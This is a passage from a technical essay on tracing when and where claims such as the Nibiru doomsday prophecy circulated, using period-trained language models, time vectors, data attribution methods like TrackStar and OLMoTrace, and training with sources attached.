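If the probe assigned the first sentence to believers in Nibiru and the second to astronomers, style could not explain the difference. A few words might still explain it, since posts on doomsday forums probably mention objects passing close to the Earth more often. The researchers would therefore need a text-only baseline trained on the same posts. They would also need many such pairs, including some about claims whose history nobody has written up.

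Swapping the styles would be another check. Morrison's page already restates the Nibiru story in a scientist's prose, and someone could describe Planet Nine in the style of ZetaTalk. A probe that tracks the claim should attribute Morrison's restatement to the believers, while one that tracks style should attribute it to the astronomers. Models trained on documents with web addresses attached might do better on this test than ordinary models.

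An intervention could then test whether the model uses the link between the claim and the community. Researchers could give the model a neutral sentence about the hidden planet, remove the direction that identifies the believers' community from its activations, and ask who makes this claim. If the model relies on that direction, its answers should get worse for this community's claims but not for other communities' claims.

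## Models trained on text from known periods

Researchers can also control which period a model learns from. If they train a model only on documents from before 1931, the statements it gives high probabilities show roughly what people had written by then. Developers call such systems vintage or historical language models.

Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*, was the largest of these models when it was released. They trained it on text up to the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come from the text. The training text for TypewriterLM, from Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) in *A Language Model from 1913*, ends just before the First World War. Grigorian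 and Yaghoobian (2026) trained the smaller *TIMECAPSULE* on mostly British publications, and Liu (2026) used classical Chinese text in *Lüshi-1840*.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | Up to 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library | 1700–1913 |
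| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents, more than a third of them parliamentary or legal | 1800–1875 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 Chinese books, 1.28 billion characters | Before 1840 |

Developers usually check such a model by measuring how improbable it makes descriptions of later events:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes)

A higher score means that the model predicted the text less well. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from a New York Times feature. The average score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same for 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The scores of three period models began to rise around their cutoffs, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed flat. Part of the rise may be trivial, because each description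 ended with the year of the event, which counted towards the score, and a number like 1985 is rare in text from before 1913.

Period models are much worse at stating what their training text contains. Luo and colleagues asked the chat versions to explain events from before their cutoffs and give the year. talkie did so correctly for 34.5 percent of the events, TypewriterLM for 6.2 percent and TimeCapsule for none. So if a period model can't describe a claim, that is weak evidence that nobody was making it.

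These models' output is also easy to overinterpret. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsule about a computer, it wrote about an enlarged right lung "infiltrated with pus". They suggest that the model followed a Victorian chain of associations from calculation to mortality statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that a small model continued an unfamiliar word with medical prose because 7 percent of its training documents were medical. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used talkie in a psychology experiment, and they warn in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that conversations with a period model don't establish what people of the period believed.

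### How later text gets in

Keeping later text out of the corpus is difficult. Some later documents have the wrong date in the catalogue, and some old books contain a modern introduction or modern footnotes. Newer transcription systems also sometimes insert modern facts as they convert page images to text. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

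Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes in the corpus. The catalogue dates journals and other serials by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as Victorian. Such leaks rarely showed in the models' answers. Talkie gave correct details of about nine of 1,025 events after its cutoff, and never with the right year. But a model that can recall only a third of what its corpus is supposed to contain will also fail to recall much of the later text that leaked in.

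Liu's corpus was harder to date because open collections of old Chinese books carry no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule misclassified the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model trained on this corpus a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name.

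For the second version, Liu had a modern language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, then deleted paragraphs containing late names and dates. A search for other signs of late text still found prefaces from the 1840s, four books that may be later than 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the finished model would have detected this material, so a model can appear to have a clean cutoff even when its corpus contains later text.

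Training a period model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influence. To train talkie, Levine and colleagues took example conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they used Claude, a modern model, to rate its answers. After this training, one earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in a modern web article. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, limiting each answer in TypewriterLM's conversational training to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

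### A cutoff is not a viewpoint

A model whose training text ends in 1930 doesn't necessarily answer as someone in 1930 would. The historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie, one such model, "what year is it?" in 100 separate runs, and reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that the median answer was around 1860. In one conversation it named James Buchanan as the current president and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes talkie's prediction that in 2026 steamships will connect London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

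The training text spans many decades, and ordinary training doesn't teach the model to treat the most recent one as the present. Breen adds that the conversational training pushed talkie's persona further back in time, since it used books such as an 1859 etiquette manual. Van Adrichem and colleagues' verb test might give a later year for talkie than 1860, since the year implied by a model's verb tenses can differ from the year it states.

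A high probability from a single period model doesn't show when in the period people were making a claim. With talkie, people may have been making it in 1850, in 1930 or throughout the years between. Narrowing down the date requires either a model that can distinguish dates within its training text or several models trained on shorter periods.

### Judging and imitating a period

*Chronologic*, the test of period writing mentioned earlier, examines whether a model can adopt a particular viewpoint from between 1831 and 1930. Each of its 866 questions, which are based on 187 texts, specifies the kind of person or publication the model should answer as. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as answered in a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay's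 famous memorandum. A wrong answer, taken from an 1882 British government commission, credits Macaulay. To choose correctly, a model has to connect a claim with the people who were making it.

One scoring method compares the probability a model gives the genuine answer with those it gives the wrong ones. talkie's base model did best overall. On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its modern twin. Some modern models scored below chance because they gave wrong answers in modern prose higher probabilities than right answers in period prose.

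In the other test, models write their own answers, and a judge compares these with genuine and wrong ones. The date predictor then estimates when the prose was written. Commercial models did far better than the others on this test. The table shows scores out of 100, except in the last column, which shows how much too modern the writing was. Genuine passages would average 90 in the third column.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing in context | Average error in date |
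|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 | 12.6 years |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 | 79.1 years |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 4.0 years |

The best models still tend to caricature the past. They give characters too many *thees* and *thous*, and make the women too pious.

They are better at spotting such faults than at avoiding them. When reasoning models had to choose between the genuine answer and one of their own that had scored below half marks, they chose the genuine one 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A poor imitation of 1884 is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks information about 1884. But a model could sometimes have picked the genuine answer without such information, just by noticing that the other one looked machine-written. All the commercial models except one fine-tuned on period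 text scored below 30 out of 100 for sounding like human writing.

A further experiment paired the questions with wrong descriptions of who was answering. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing in context, and by six or seven points on the other types of question. GPT-5.4 therefore uses the description of a source to predict what that source would say. The experiment doesn't test whether it could infer the source from a claim alone.

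### Modern models and old weather reports

A model trained on text from every period may also interpret an old document using later information. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six modern models 702 weather reports from 1500 to 2000, mostly in German. They had each model rate how warm or cold a month had been for its time and place, from −3 to +3, and compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians.

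On average, all six models rated months before 1800 as too cold, and most rated later months as too warm. In every model, the error shifted towards warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. The effect is small, since the year of a report accounts for about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the errors. The trend hardly changed when Creanga and Dinu removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and repeated the test on four of the models.

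Creanga and Dinu conclude that the models apply present-day expectations regardless of a report's date. But a fixed expectation of warmth should raise the ratings equally in every century, and these errors changed with the century, so the models must have been responding to something in the reports that also changed, such as spelling. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that two-digit years and the standard format of later weather reports remained in the text, and that words for frost or mild weather may have changed their meaning. The models may have inferred the period from such clues and assumed that later meant warmer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a model trained only on text from before 1850 couldn't have learned about modern warming.

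### Dividing recent text by period

The models above cover long periods that ended before anyone was writing about Nibiru. Other researchers have divided recent text into single years or pairs of years. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned copies of T5, an older Google model, on news or tweets from one year or month at a time. For each period t they computed a *time vector*:

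τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre and θ_t are the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Adding τ_t to θ_pre gives a model adapted to period t. These models did best on text from their own year and steadily worse on text from years further away. Models adapted to a single month also did relatively well on the same month in other years. Time vectors from nearby periods pointed in similar directions, and the similarity between two vectors was strongly related to how well a model from one period predicted news from the other.

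Nylund and colleagues also adapted a model to years it had no data for by averaging the vectors for the first and last years of a dataset. When they tested it on the years in between, the F1 score for classifying political affiliation rose from about 0.69 with either vector alone to 0.78, compared with 0.83 for fine-tuning on the right year. Training on text from a certain time therefore changes a model's weights in a way that reflects that time. However, each vector comes from a separate copy of the model, so this doesn't show that one model trained on all the years together would distinguish between them.

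Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, kept them apart by design. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a separate model of 480 million weights on each. To answer a question about a given year, their system leaves out every model whose slice is later and combines the rest:

p(next | text) = Σ_k w_k · p_k(next | text)

Here p_k is the prediction of the model for slice k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. This is like the average over possible sources, but it leaves out sources from after the year of the question.

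Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change, whose wrong answers had been right in other years. It did about 3 percent better than ordinary models with 3 billion weights, and they report up to 15 percent fewer errors that relied on later knowledge. Separating the text lowers general performance, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. Average accuracy on eight general tests was 0.496, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

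### Dating a claim with a series of models

Faro and colleagues suggest comparing the models in such a series to trace how facts and language change. The same comparison could show when a claim began circulating. If people began making the claim in a certain period, models trained on text from that period should give it a higher probability than earlier models do. This would not show that any one model stores the date, because the date comes from comparing models.

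Liu trained two small models on the same Chinese books, but gave one an extra 2.7 percent of text, mostly court records of the reigns after 1820 and books from after 1840. Liu then tested both on a year-by-year history compiled in the twentieth century. For events up to the 1810s, the two models predicted the text almost equally well. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them needed 7 percent more bits per character, and from the 1840s it needed 10 to 20 percent more. The comparison therefore correctly identified the years the added records were about, which are subject dates. To find a circulation date, researchers would have to divide the training text by when it was written.

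The procedure for a claim would start with a model for each period t. For each model, researchers would compute how much less probable the claim is than a neutral control sentence of similar length:

D_t = log₂ p_t(control) − log₂ p_t(claim)

Some models predict everything better than others, often because they had more training text, so a control is needed. Suppose the claim is "A hidden planet will pass close to the Earth and cause a disaster", and the control is "A faint moon will pass close to the planet and cause an eclipse". The numbers in this table are invented. The second and third columns give −log₂ p for each sentence, in bits.

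| Period of training text | Claim | Control | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| 1995–1998 | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| 1999–2002 | 53 | 42 | 11 |
| 2003–2006 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| 2007–2010 | 46 | 39 | 7 |
| 2011–2014 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 2015–2018 | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| 2019–2022 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

D would fall after Lieder founded ZetaTalk, rise a little after the failed prediction of May 2003, and reach its lowest point around 2012. Each one-bit fall doubles the claim's probability relative to the control, so the seven-bit fall between the first period and 1999–2002 makes it 128 times as probable. The claim's score alone would be misleading for 2003–2006, when it improves by one bit only because that period's model predicts both sentences better.

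The same calculation would estimate where a claim was circulating if each model were trained on text from one community instead of one period. A single model trained with a date before each document might replace the series of period models.

Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which financial researchers built to test forecasts without later information. These models could cover the 2012 and 2017 versions of the Nibiru claim, but not its beginnings. If each training set includes everything up to its cutoff, the score will stay low even after people lose interest, because the old posts remain in the data. Researchers would then have to look at how much the score changes from year to year.

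Sparse data is probably the most serious difficulty. Faro and colleagues had 24.8 billion tokens for 2017–2018 but only 8.7 billion for 2013–2014. A control sentence corrects only for a model's general ability and can't recover a claim from a small newsgroup that barely appears in the data. Differences between nearby years are also small in ordinary text. In Nylund and colleagues' news experiments, fine-tuning on the right year instead of the last year of the dataset reduced perplexity from 13.84 to 13.65, a difference of 0.02 bits per token, or 0.4 bits for a 20-token sentence. A new claim might produce a much larger difference, but researchers would still need many paraphrases, many controls and repeated training runs to distinguish it from noise. Liu used more than 700,000 characters of test text, and even then two training runs on the same corpus differed by up to 3 percent in some decades.

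Reprints and old pages make the dates less accurate. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by download date, which can be years after the date of writing. In a series built this way, a claim may seem to have started later than it did and to have lasted after people stopped repeating it. Misdated serials like those Luo and colleagues found would instead make a claim look too old.

Vocabulary changes as well. A sentence containing "Nibiru" would mostly date the spread of the name, since people could have predicted a collision with a hidden planet without using it. Wording has a large effect on these models even when no new names are involved. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Liu found a similar effect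 in a third model, trained only on books from before the Qing dynasty began in 1644. For events after 1840, it needed 17 percent more bits per character than the model trained on books up to 1840. Neither corpus was meant to cover those events, but the later model had the advantage of training on Qing official prose. To reduce this problem, researchers could write several versions of the claim in the language of each period and use the most probable version for each model.

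Refutations that repeat the claim would lower D too. Researchers could check for the influence of refutations by adding "Astronomers say that this is" after the claim and comparing the probabilities that each period's model gives to "true" and "false".

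## Tracing a claim to the documents that taught it

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can look up who was making a claim in that text, and when. They can compare this record with the date or community that a probe predicts from the model's activations, or with the model's own answer. They can also use *data attribution* methods to estimate which documents taught the model the claim. These methods link documents to outputs whether or not the model has retained anything about where the documents came from.

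Searching for documents that state a claim can give different results from tracing which documents taught it to the model. A page stating that Nibiru will hit the Earth may have had little effect on the model, and a page that never mentions Nibiru may have made the model more likely to repeat the claim.

### Estimating a document's influence

The obvious way to measure what a document taught a model is to train the model again without it and see how the predictions change. Nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from one trained model. The formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it, is

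I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is a query such as "Nibiru will hit the Earth", and L is the loss, or training penalty. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each of the model's weights, showing how quickly the loss on z would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(q) is the corresponding gradient for the query. The Hessian H is a table showing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes.

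In theory, training ends at weights where the gradients of all n documents sum to zero. Without z, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and the weights shift by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n until they do. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. The formula leaves out 1/n, which is the same for every document. A positive score means the loss would have been higher without z, so z made the query's words more probable.

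The Hessian can change which document ranks highest. Suppose a model has only two weights, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and the gradients of documents A and B are (3, 0) and (0, 3). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3. If the average loss curves steeply along the first weight, with a value of 4 in the Hessian, and gently along the second, with a value of 0.5, dividing by these values gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 6. B now scores higher because the other documents constrain the second weight less.

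A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion numbers in every gradient and 64 billion billion in its Hessian, so researchers must approximate both. The theory also fits language models poorly. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train networks until the loss reaches a minimum, and that the usual mathematical repairs change what the formula estimates. Removing one document at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If a hundred doomsday sites carry the same text, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though together they taught the model the claim.

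### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

The first method to cover the full training text of a fairly large model was TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, the filtered web corpus, which they split into 365 million passages. For each passage and query they computed

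G(z) = R^(−1/2) P ( ∇L(z) / √V )

V is the typical squared size of each entry of the gradient, so dividing by √V stops a few large entries from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Even after this compression, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. R approximates the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimated it from the compressed gradients, giving extra weight to the queries' gradients to reduce the effect of wording that all the queries share. TrackStar's score is the cosine of the angle between G for the passage and G for the query.

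Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, and with Gecko, a text-embedding model. They used another model to check whether each passage stated the fact. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. It also shows the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of a score given to each fact: 1 if the first passage stating it ranked first, 1/2 if that passage ranked second, and so on. They measured influence by training the model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose, then averaging over the top ten passages.

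| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer more than sentences known to state the fact did.

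Some of TrackStar's choices suggest why. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the name. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics retrieved for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. The passages that taught the model a very common fact may also rank low, because their gradients are small once the model has learned it.

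So the dates and websites of the most influential documents are not a record of when and where people made a claim. For Nibiru, those documents might include pages about Planet Nine, other failed prophecies or the Sumerians. A keyword search comes closer to such a record, but it doesn't show which pages the model learned from. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer, so the influential documents and the search results may overlap more in current models.

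Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution using models whose training text was known. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both parts of certain facts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named just one part if that part was not too common. This lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. The full model had learned 261 facts that the filtered one had not, presumably from the removed sentences. But of the ten sentences that one leading method ranked as most influential for each fact, 66 percent named only one part and 19 percent named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the method gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text.

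The methods did better on some rules of grammar, where up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction. The methods may therefore be better at finding where a model learned a community's way of writing than where it learned a claim. But these models were small, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing their training data.

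Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the formula in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They adjust a model to make a text it has generated more probable, and separately to make that text less probable, then measure how the loss changes on each training document. They report that this method outperforms earlier ones and can trace style as well as facts.

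### Searching for the same words

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the words of the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) do this in *OLMoTrace*, a public tool for the open OLMo models. For the largest of these models at the time, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, and discards any that lie inside a longer match. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
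2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the search terms.

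Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the program uses an index called infini-gram. The index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the program can count them without reading the rest of the text. If the whole phrase is missing, the longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

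For most documents from the main training stage, users can see the address of the original web page. OLMoTrace can therefore show where some of the wording in an answer appeared, whether or not the model represents that information. It searches only after the model has finished the answer, unlike systems that train a model to cite its sources. Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and doesn't necessarily support it. If a claim appears on thousands of pages, ten random matches are also unlikely to include the page where it first appeared.

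Exact matching misses paraphrases. If the model writes "A hidden planet will pass close to the Earth" and the training page reads "An unseen world is about to sweep past us", the two sentences share no phrase. Morrison's refutation, however, could match the claim exactly.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, address the same weakness for computer code. Their system finds the 100 most similar snippets by comparing vectors, then ranks them by short sequences of characters that survive small changes, such as renaming some variables. A similar search could find reworded claims. But Gurioli and colleagues leave out looser kinds of similarity, because a snippet might then derive from many sources and have no single right answer. A widely retold conspiracy theory has the same problem. Even if Lieder started the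 Nibiru story, a model's version may combine hundreds of retellings.

### Averaging over kinds of page

Because scores for single documents are so unreliable, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, averaged them over groups. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose training text contains 1.26 billion different documents. Classifiers sorted most of these by 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums, which makes 576 combinations. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to estimate their influence on the model's answers to four sets of test questions. For each combination k they computed

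average influence = (1/|D_k|) Σ_j (1/|Q|) Σ_q s(j, q)

D_k is the set of sampled documents of that kind, Q is the set of questions, and s(j, q) is the influence of document j on question q.

Different kinds of page influenced the questions about everyday social situations than influenced the other three sets, which covered science and the social sciences. Across the 576 kinds of page, influence on the everyday social questions had a correlation of 0.06 to 0.22 with influence on the other sets, while the correlations among those three sets were 0.76 to 0.86. Customer support pages about literature had the highest average influence on the everyday social questions, an odd result that shows how much the method depends on the classifiers' labels.

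To check whether the influential documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget them and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from forgetting random documents on the same topic. The conference version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), reports that accuracy on the social questions typically fell 1.6 percentage points more when the model forgot the influential documents. The difference was at most 0.2 points for two of the other question sets, and for the fourth, forgetting random documents lowered accuracy slightly more. Averaging therefore gave a clear, confirmed result for only one of the four sets.

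The same calculation could group documents by year and website instead of topic and format. It would show whether a model's tendency to repeat the Nibiru claim comes mainly from pages written around 2003 or around 2012. Researchers would have to multiply each group's average influence by its number of documents, because the average doesn't reflect the group's size. A newsgroup with 200 posts might have the highest influence per document but account for little of the total compared with a tabloid with 2 million pages.

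### Drawing out theories without the training data

All of these methods need the training text, which most developers keep private. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) tried to find out without this text what an earlier model, GPT-2, had memorised. They chose 17 well-known topics from Wikipedia and wrote neutral openings, such as "The Earth is" for the flat Earth theory. GPT-2 continued each opening 20 times. Crowdworkers compared the continuations with a description of the known theories, and the researchers checked any that the workers marked as affirming a theory. "The Earth is flat" counted as affirming one, but a sentence calling this a conspiracy theory did not.

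GPT-2 generally affirmed more conspiracy theories when Levy and colleagues made its word choice less random, which suggests that it gave some of the theories a high probability rather than producing them by chance. This was clearest for topics such as UFOs, the Moon landing and the 11 September attacks. Levy and colleagues distinguish between text copied from the training data, text that restates ideas in the data, and text that the model invents. They did not have the data, so they could not separate the first two and counted both as memorised. Their method can show that a model has absorbed a theory, but not from whom or when.

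### A direct test

With an open model such as OLMo, researchers could compare a claim's occurrences in the training text with probe results and the model's answers. They would need many claims whose dates and websites they know from other evidence.

An obvious place to look is *LOCO*, a corpus of conspiracy texts. Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2021) searched for 47 topics, from the death of Princess Diana to chemtrails, and collected 23,937 documents from 58 conspiracy websites and 72,806 from 92 mainstream ones. They recorded the web address of every document, but found dates for only 57 percent of the conspiracy documents and 69 percent of the mainstream ones. A date may be when the text was written or when it was uploaded. They also excluded forums and blogs. The earliest dated conspiracy document is from 2004, nine years after Lieder founded ZetaTalk, and Nibiru is not one of the topics.

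LOCO could therefore supply claims and the names of some sites that published them, but researchers would need other sources to establish when most of the claims began. Theories about an event at least have an earliest possible date, which for the disappearance of Flight MH370 is 8 March 2014. The test should also include claims about much older events, like the 1969 Moon landing, so that the date of the event differs from the date when the claim was circulating.

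The next step is to count how often each claim appears in the training text. Researchers could use infini-gram to search for several wordings of the claim, add a vector search for paraphrases, and sort the results by website and year of writing. They should search both the version used in training and the version from before the developers removed duplicates, because removing duplicates hides how widely people copied a page.

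Researchers would then have to separate pages that endorse the claim from pages that debunk it. They couldn't rely on the website alone, because when Miani and colleagues judged a sample of documents without knowing their source, they classified 85 percent of those from conspiracy sites as conspiratorial. Searching for the word "conspiracy" doesn't help either, because it and related words were about equally common in documents from conspiracy sites and other sites, after adjusting for document length. Mompelat, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *How “Loco” Is the LOCO Corpus?*, had people label some of the documents by looking for signs that the writer believed in a conspiracy. The annotators agreed substantially, and found that some documents in the conspiracy category didn't belong there. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, annotated shorter extracts for habits of reasoning,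 such as treating evidence against a theory as part of the plot. For this test, people would have to label a sample of pages by their attitude to the particular claim, then use those labels to train and check a classifier for the rest.

The probe and the model's answers should also produce a share for each year. Researchers could give the model the bare claim, as in the tests of circulation date and source community, and have the probe predict a probability for every year. They could ask the model many times when people were making the claim and count the years it gives. One way to compare the results is

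distance = Σ_t |F(t) − G(t)|

F(t) is the share of endorsing pages written up to the end of year t, and G(t) is the share that the probe or the model assigns to those years. The distance is the average number of years the pages would have to move to match the prediction. The following table uses invented numbers for Nibiru, grouped into seven-year periods.

| Period | Endorsing pages | Debunking pages | Probe | Model's answers |
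|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | 15% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 2002–2008 | 15% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| 2009–2015 | 50% | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| 2016–2022 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 13% |

Each period is seven years, so the probe's estimate is about 0.7 years from the endorsing pages and 2.7 from the debunking ones. The model's answers are 3.0 years from the endorsing pages and 1.4 from the debunking ones. This would suggest that the activations hold something close to the claim's actual history, while the model's answers reflect when journalists and astronomers were writing about it. For websites, which have no natural order, researchers could add up the absolute differences between the shares and halve the total.

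Most web text is recent, so many claims will have similar records, and a probe that predicted 2012 for every claim could do fairly well. A small distance between prediction and record would therefore not be enough by itself. The prediction of the probe being tested should also be closer to each claim's own record than to the records of other claims on similar subjects, and the probe should be more accurate than a program given only the claim's words.

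Researchers could rule out answers learned from written histories by choosing obscure claims, or by inventing claims and adding synthetic documents about them to the training text, each with an assigned date and website. Assigning the dates at random would keep the model from inferring them from the subject. Retraining with different dates would show whether the probe's predictions and the model's answers change to match.

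Published work has covered several of these steps separately. Miani and colleagues recorded sites and some dates, Mompelat and colleagues separated believers from other writers, and OLMoTrace's index can count phrases in a full training corpus. Nobody appears to have counted endorsements of a set of claims in a model's training text by year and website, or compared such counts with the model's activations and answers.

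## Training with dates and sources attached

Developers can also add provenance to the training data by labeling each document with its source or date. Most methods put the label in front of the text, which teaches a model what text to expect from a source. Putting the label at the end teaches it what source to expect from a text, which is closer to what a question about a claim's origin requires.

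### Source codes that work in both directions

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text from known sources, including Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, a library of old books and 45 subreddits. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each with a code for its source. Documents from OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages, also began with their web address.

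Changing the code or address changes what the model writes. When Keskar and colleagues gave it an invented CNN address containing the date 20 September 2007 and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm", it wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. With 2014 in the address, it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018, about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The model had learned to connect a date in an address with that year's events, though the date a news report is written and the date of the events it describes are usually the same.

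Researchers can also use CTRL's codes to identify a sentence's likely source. They can run the sentence after each code, record the probability the model assigns to it, and then use Bayes' rule to compare the sources. An ordinary model may infer a source as it processes text, but nobody can directly set that source and see how the model's predictions change.

As an invented example, suppose that "A hidden planet will pass close to the Earth" has a surprisal of 40 bits after the code for r/conspiracy, 43 after r/science and 46 after Wikipedia. Each additional three bits makes the sentence eight times less likely, so if the three sources are equally common, the probabilities that it came from each are 88, 11 and 1 percent. If Wikipedia supplies 98 percent of the text and each forum 1 percent, Wikipedia becomes the most likely source, at 58 percent.

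Keskar and colleagues found that weighting sources by their real shares of the training data favoured large sources too heavily, so they treated all sources as equally common. Their method therefore picks the source where a sentence is most typical, whereas using the real shares would pick the source it probably came from. A small newsgroup of Nibiru believers would hardly ever come first if the real shares were used.

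They illustrate the method with nine sentences and don't measure its accuracy. Some results are sensible, such as r/legaladvice for a complaint about a landlord suing over unpaid rent. The table shows the three most probable sources for two opposite claims, each with and without a full stop.

| Claim | With a full stop | Without a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a lie | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
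| Global warming is a real phenomenon | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

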